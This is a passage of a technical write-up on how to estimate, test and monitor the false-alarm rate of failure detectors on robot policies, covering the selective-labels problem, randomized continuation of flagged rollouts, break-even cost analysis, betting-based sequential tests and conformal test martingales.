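Tests on real robots are often still smaller. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), a detector raised one false alarm in 8 successes on a stove task. The paper lists this as 13%, but the exact confidence interval is 0.3% to 53%. *RoboMonitor* (2026) observed no false recovery triggers in 40 real reel-packing trials. Those trials contained 18 failures, so at least 22 trials had no failure. Zero false alarms in 22 trials gives an upper confidence bound of only 13%.

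### Why calibration rollouts cannot also test the threshold

With 19 calibration rollouts and a 5% target, the threshold is the highest of their peak scores, so none of them can exceed it, whatever the detector, task or robot. With 39 rollouts, exactly one always exceeds the threshold. Reporting the zero count from 19 rollouts as a 0% false-alarm rate would be wrong, because the average rate is 5%.

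Under the beta law, the strongest claim that 19 calibration successes can support is that the false-alarm rate is below about 15%, with 95% confidence. This assumes that they resemble future successes. Checking this assumption requires new successes recorded on other days.

Huang and colleagues kept the two sets apart in their surgical-robot study. The separation is easy to lose by accident. An engineer who tries five thresholds on the test successes and keeps the best one has turned the test set into a calibration set. Similarly, if a threshold fails its test, the engineer can reset it on the test successes but then needs new ones to test the replacement. (Learn-then-Test avoids this problem with its fixed testing order.)

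### False alarms that nobody sees

When an alarm stops the robot in service, nobody learns whether the rollout would have succeeded. Suppose a robot makes 400 attempts, and 80 raise an alarm and stop. 252 of the other 320 succeed. Any number of the 80 stopped rollouts might have succeeded, so the false-alarm rate could be anything from 0% to $80/(80+252)$, or 24%, even though the log contains no rollout that raised an alarm and then succeeded.

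Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of a bank, which never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid their loans. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), doctors' treatment decisions after a cardiac arrest determine which patients' recovery outcomes are observed. In both cases, evaluating a model only on the known outcomes can give a biased estimate of its performance.

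Most studies of robot failure detectors avoid the problem by working offline. Agia, for example, recorded complete rollouts before running the detectors on them, so every flagged rollout had a known outcome. The problem can return if a person ends attempts that look hopeless, as the operator did in the stove experiment. The robot might have recovered in some of them, but an alarm on any of them still counts as correct.

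Standard service logs aren't enough to measure a detector's false-alarm rate. *Habilis-β* (2026) evaluates a VLA policy by running it continuously, typically for an hour, and recording each time it exceeds a task's time limit or an operator aborts. From a log like this, we could calculate how often a detector interrupts the work, but not how many of the interruptions were unnecessary.

### Letting a random share continue

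The remedy is to let the robot continue under supervision after a randomly chosen share of alarms and to stop it after the rest.

Suppose 20 of the 80 flagged rollouts continue, and 12 of them succeed. That is 60%, which implies 48 false alarms among the 80. With the 252 unflagged successes, the estimated rate is

$$\frac{48}{48+252} = 16\%.$$

The exact interval for 12 in 20 is 36% to 81%, so the false-alarm rate is roughly between 10% and 20%. Letting 40 runs continue would narrow this to about 12% to 19% if 24 succeeded, but the robot would then continue 16 failed runs to the end instead of 8.

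The same 20 rollouts also correct the other figures. Without the detector, the robot would have succeeded in 300 of 400 attempts (75%), rather than the 252 recorded in the log. The detector caught only 32 of the robot's 100 failures.

The supervisor must choose at random which rollouts to let continue. If only the promising ones continue, more than 60% will succeed and the estimate will be too high. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026), which obtains a limited number of true outcomes to bound a deployed model's current error, calls uniform sampling the key condition for its guarantee. The supervisor may also need to step in during a continued rollout, which leaves its outcome unknown. The report should give the estimate with such rollouts counted as failures and again with them counted as successes. With 12 successes, 5 failures and 3 interventions, the two estimates are 16% and 19%.

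In medicine, *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes a similar method, which is to withhold a risk score from some patients so that treatment guided by the score does not distort the data used to update it. The paper also works out how large this group should be. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) points out that the patients held out lose any benefit of the score. No published robot deployment appears to have measured a detector's false-alarm rate by letting a random share of flagged rollouts continue.

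### When continuing is unsafe

A flagged rollout should not continue if a failure could injure someone, destroy something expensive or be impossible to undo. A robot that may drop a plush toy can continue, but one pouring boiling water or holding a surgical needle in tissue should stop.

The share of flagged rollouts that continue can differ between tasks. If half of the flagged toy rollouts continue but only a tenth of the flagged crockery rollouts do, each success among the continued rollouts counts as two false alarms for toys and ten for crockery. If no flagged crockery rollouts continue, weighting cannot recover the missing outcomes, and the operator can state a false-alarm rate only for the toys.

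For the unsafe tasks, an engineer can repeat the flagged scene with a harmless substitute, such as cold water, although the substitute may change the scores. The engineer can also use simulation. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes how Waymo simulates what its cars would have done if the trained operator had not taken over. Those simulations cover only a few seconds after the takeover. A robot arm may need another half minute of contact with objects to finish its task, which is probably much harder to simulate accurately.

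If the whole task takes place in a simulator, the outcome can be known exactly. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) saved the state of the simulated robot and its policy throughout each rollout, then restored it to try different responses. The restored robot reproduced its recorded motion in all 3,000 replays.

They also measured false-alarm rates on unmonitored rollouts, choosing thresholds for a 5% target on one set and applying them to others. A simple detector, which measures how long the gripper has gone without moving more than a centimetre, raised false alarms on 7.25% of successes with one policy and 7.04% with another. Those test rollouts came from the same basic tasks as the rollouts used to set the thresholds. A SAFE-style detector tested on held-out tasks averaged 26.5%, over five times its target.

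### The rate an operator can afford

Meeting the target doesn't make a detector worth using. If an alarm makes the robot reset and start again, each caught failure saves the remaining time of a doomed attempt, and each false alarm wastes an attempt. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues derive the false-alarm rate at which the two balance:

$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{d \times \text{time saved per caught failure}}{\text{cost of a false alarm}},$$

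where $p$ is the share of attempts that fail and $d$ the share of failures caught. They measure cost in resets and assume that a typical successful attempt takes time worth a tenth of a reset. For one policy, 13.7% of attempts failed and the gripper detector caught 88% of failures. It caught them late, so each catch saved only 0.09 resets, while a false alarm cost 1.24. The balance is at

$$f^* = 0.159 \times \frac{0.88 \times 0.09}{1.24} \approx 1\%.$$

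At its actual false-alarm rate of 7.25%, the detector raised the cost per completed task above the cost with no detector. With the two main policies, even a detector that caught every failure at the first step could have a false-alarm rate of at most 2.0 to 3.3% before it raised that cost.

These numbers depend on a model in which lost time is the only harm from a failure. In the same example, if each caught failure also prevented damage equivalent to about 0.6 resets, a false-alarm rate of 7.25% would break even. An engineer should therefore calculate the break-even rate before the test and compare the interval with both that rate and $\alpha$.

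### Checking after every rollout

The exact interval assumes that the engineer checks once, after a number of successes chosen beforehand. Checking repeatedly and stopping at the first bad result raises the chance of rejecting a good threshold. If the true false-alarm rate is 10%, the probability of five or more alarms in 20 successes is 4.3%, and that of eight or more in 40 is 4.2%. An engineer who checks at both points has a 6.7% chance of rejecting the threshold, and further checks increase it. In simulations in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021), the error rate of an ordinary 10% confidence bound, recomputed as data arrived, quickly exceeded 10%.

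A betting test allows a check after every rollout. To test whether the false-alarm rate is at most 10%:

1. Start with an imaginary wealth of 1.
2. Before each new success, choose a stake $\lambda$ between 0 and 10.
3. Multiply the wealth by $1 + \lambda(e - 0.1)$, where $e$ is 1 if the success raised an alarm and 0 if it did not.
4. Reject the threshold if the wealth ever reaches 20.

With $\lambda = 2$, a successful run multiplies the wealth by 0.8 if no alarm sounds and by 2.8 if one does. If the true false-alarm rate is 10%, the average factor is $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 2.8 = 1$, so the bet is fair. At lower rates the wealth shrinks on average. By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts with 1 and has no favourable bets has at most a 1/20 chance of ever reaching 20. This wealth is called an e-value.

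| Success | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | no | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Wealth | 0.80 | 2.24 | 1.79 | 1.43 | 4.01 | 3.21 | 8.99 | 7.19 | 20.1 |

Four alarms in nine successful rollouts are enough to reject. If the true false-alarm rate is 39%, as in the shifted-normal example, the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 11 successes. If the rate is 20%, it takes about 110 successes, or about 70 with a stake of 1.1. The engineer may change the stake between rollouts, as long as each stake depends only on earlier results.

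Reversing the bet can show that the false-alarm rate is below 10%. *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro, 2024) uses the factor $1 + \lambda(0.1 - e)$, where $e$ is 1 for a false alarm and 0 otherwise. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the product of these factors reaches 20 after 62 successful rollouts in a row without an alarm, and each false alarm adds about 12 to the number required.

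They also handle outcomes that are known only for a random share of cases, by dividing each by its probability of being observed. The same idea carries over to a robot whose alarms usually stop it. If a quarter of flagged rollouts continue, a continued rollout that succeeds multiplies the wealth by $1 + \lambda \times 0.9/0.25$, and an unflagged success multiplies it by $1 - 0.1\lambda$. Failures and stopped rollouts leave it unchanged. In the example with 400 rollouts and a stake of 0.2, the wealth ends at

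$$1.72^{12} \times 0.98^{252} \approx 4.1,$$

which is too little to reject a 10% rate even though the estimate is 16%. At these rates, the wealth would typically reach 20 after about 850 rollouts. If every flagged rollout continued, it would take about 230 with a suitable stake.

Podkopaev and Ramdas compare a new error rate with an old one, and warn only when the increase exceeds a chosen tolerance. In one experiment, they calibrated an image classifier's label sets to miss the true label at most 10% of the time, then added fog to the images. Only the heaviest of three fog levels consistently raised the miss rate by more than the tolerance of 5 percentage points, so an obvious visual change can leave a calibrated error rate nearly the same.

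Robot researchers use sequential tests to compare policies with less robot time, as in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) and *Beyond Binary Success* (2026). Applying these tests to a detector's false alarms requires an outcome for each rollout. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the labelling effort by combining a few true outcomes with many predicted ones. For a robot, a program that judges success from the final image could supply predictions for unflagged rollouts, but not for stopped ones, which have no final image to judge.

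### Monitoring scores without outcomes

A conformal test martingale looks for changes in the scores alone, so nobody has to record outcomes. It also uses betting:

1. Start with the peak scores of rollouts recorded while the detector worked well.
2. When a new rollout ends, compute $r$, the share of all peaks so far that lie below the new one, with ties broken at random.
3. Multiply the wealth by $1 + \eta(r - \tfrac12)$, where $\eta$ is a stake between −2 and 2. A positive stake bets that scores have risen.
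4. Raise an alert when the wealth reaches 20.

If old and new rollouts are exchangeable, $r$ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the bet is fair. If peaks rise by one standard deviation, $r$ averages 0.76. With a stake of 1 and a large record of old peaks, the alert then typically comes after about 14 rollouts.

The old record should include failures, because the new rollouts will too. If alarms stop the robot, the engineer must also cut each old rollout at its first alarm, or the new peaks will look too low.

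New peaks join the pool used to rank later ones, which weakens the evidence of a shift. If every new peak exceeds all 20 old ones, the next rollout ranks on average at the 75th percentile after 20 new rollouts and at the 55th after 180. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) avoids this by ranking against a fixed reference set, with a penalty for its sampling error. With the simplest penalty and 20 reference peaks, a bet on higher scores gains only if new rollouts rank above the 80th percentile on average. It would miss a rise of one standard deviation, which can increase the false-alarm rate from 10% to 39%. Detecting that rise requires at least 28 reference peaks.

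Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, tested label-free monitors on a simulated aircraft that steers along a runway by camera. Their network guesses whether a sample is old or new. Each correct guess multiplies a running score, called the wealth, by 1.46, and each wrong guess multiplies it by 0.54. The monitor raises an alert when the wealth reaches 100, which takes at least 13 rounds. On average, it detected added camera noise in 15 rounds and a new airport in 22, whereas a standard conformal martingale took 38 and 63. Neither method raised a false alert in 100 repetitions.

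Hindy and colleagues ran one monitor on the images and another on the aircraft's position relative to the centre line. Noise changes only the images, while a new airport changes both. A robot operator could likewise monitor the first image and the peak score of each run separately. An alert on the images alone would suggest that the threshold may still work, and an alert on the scores would be a stronger reason to test the threshold.

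Without outcomes, though, a monitor cannot measure the false-alarm rate. Suppose a robot succeeds in 70% of attempts, and its detector flags 10% of successes and 70% of failures, or 28% of all rollouts. On a new set of tasks, the robot succeeds in 90% of attempts, and the detector flags 23% of successes and 70% of failures. It still flags about 28% of all rollouts, although the false-alarm rate has more than doubled. The monitor can also raise an alert when the false-alarm rate is unchanged, because scores rise even if the only change is that the robot fails more often.

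Podkopaev and Ramdas found three further limits, even with scores that used the true labels:

- The wealth behaved much the same under a slow harmless drift and a slow harmful one.
- A shift present from the first rollout went undetected, because the new data were consistent with each other. A monitor that starts with a new task and has no old peaks is in this position. With 100 old points to start from, many of the 50 runs still missed a harmful shift.
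- After a while the wealth can fall again, as the shifted data become the new normal.

### When to test again

An alert from a label-free monitor is a reason to run the labelled test again. Some changes call for one without waiting for an alert:

| Event | What to do |
|---|---|
| New policy version, including light fine-tuning | Test before the new version enters service |
| Moved or replaced camera | Restore the old view if possible, then run a short test |
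| New objects, rooms or instructions | Test on successes from the new conditions only |
| Longer task or time limit | Test with rollouts that run to the new limit |
| New controller speed or number of actions per plan | Convert the score to seconds, then test |

The new test should count only successes recorded after the change. Pooling 100 old successes that had 5 false alarms with 10 new ones that had 4 gives a combined rate of about 8%, which hides the 40% rate in the new conditions.

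If operators run ten tests a year, each with a 5% chance of rejecting a good threshold, the chance of at least one wrong rejection is up to 40%. Requiring a wealth of 100 instead of 20 lowers this maximum to about 10%, but the test then takes about 50% longer to reject a bad threshold. If the only consequence of a wrong rejection is having to collect 19 successes to reset the threshold, the limit of 20 is probably the better choice.
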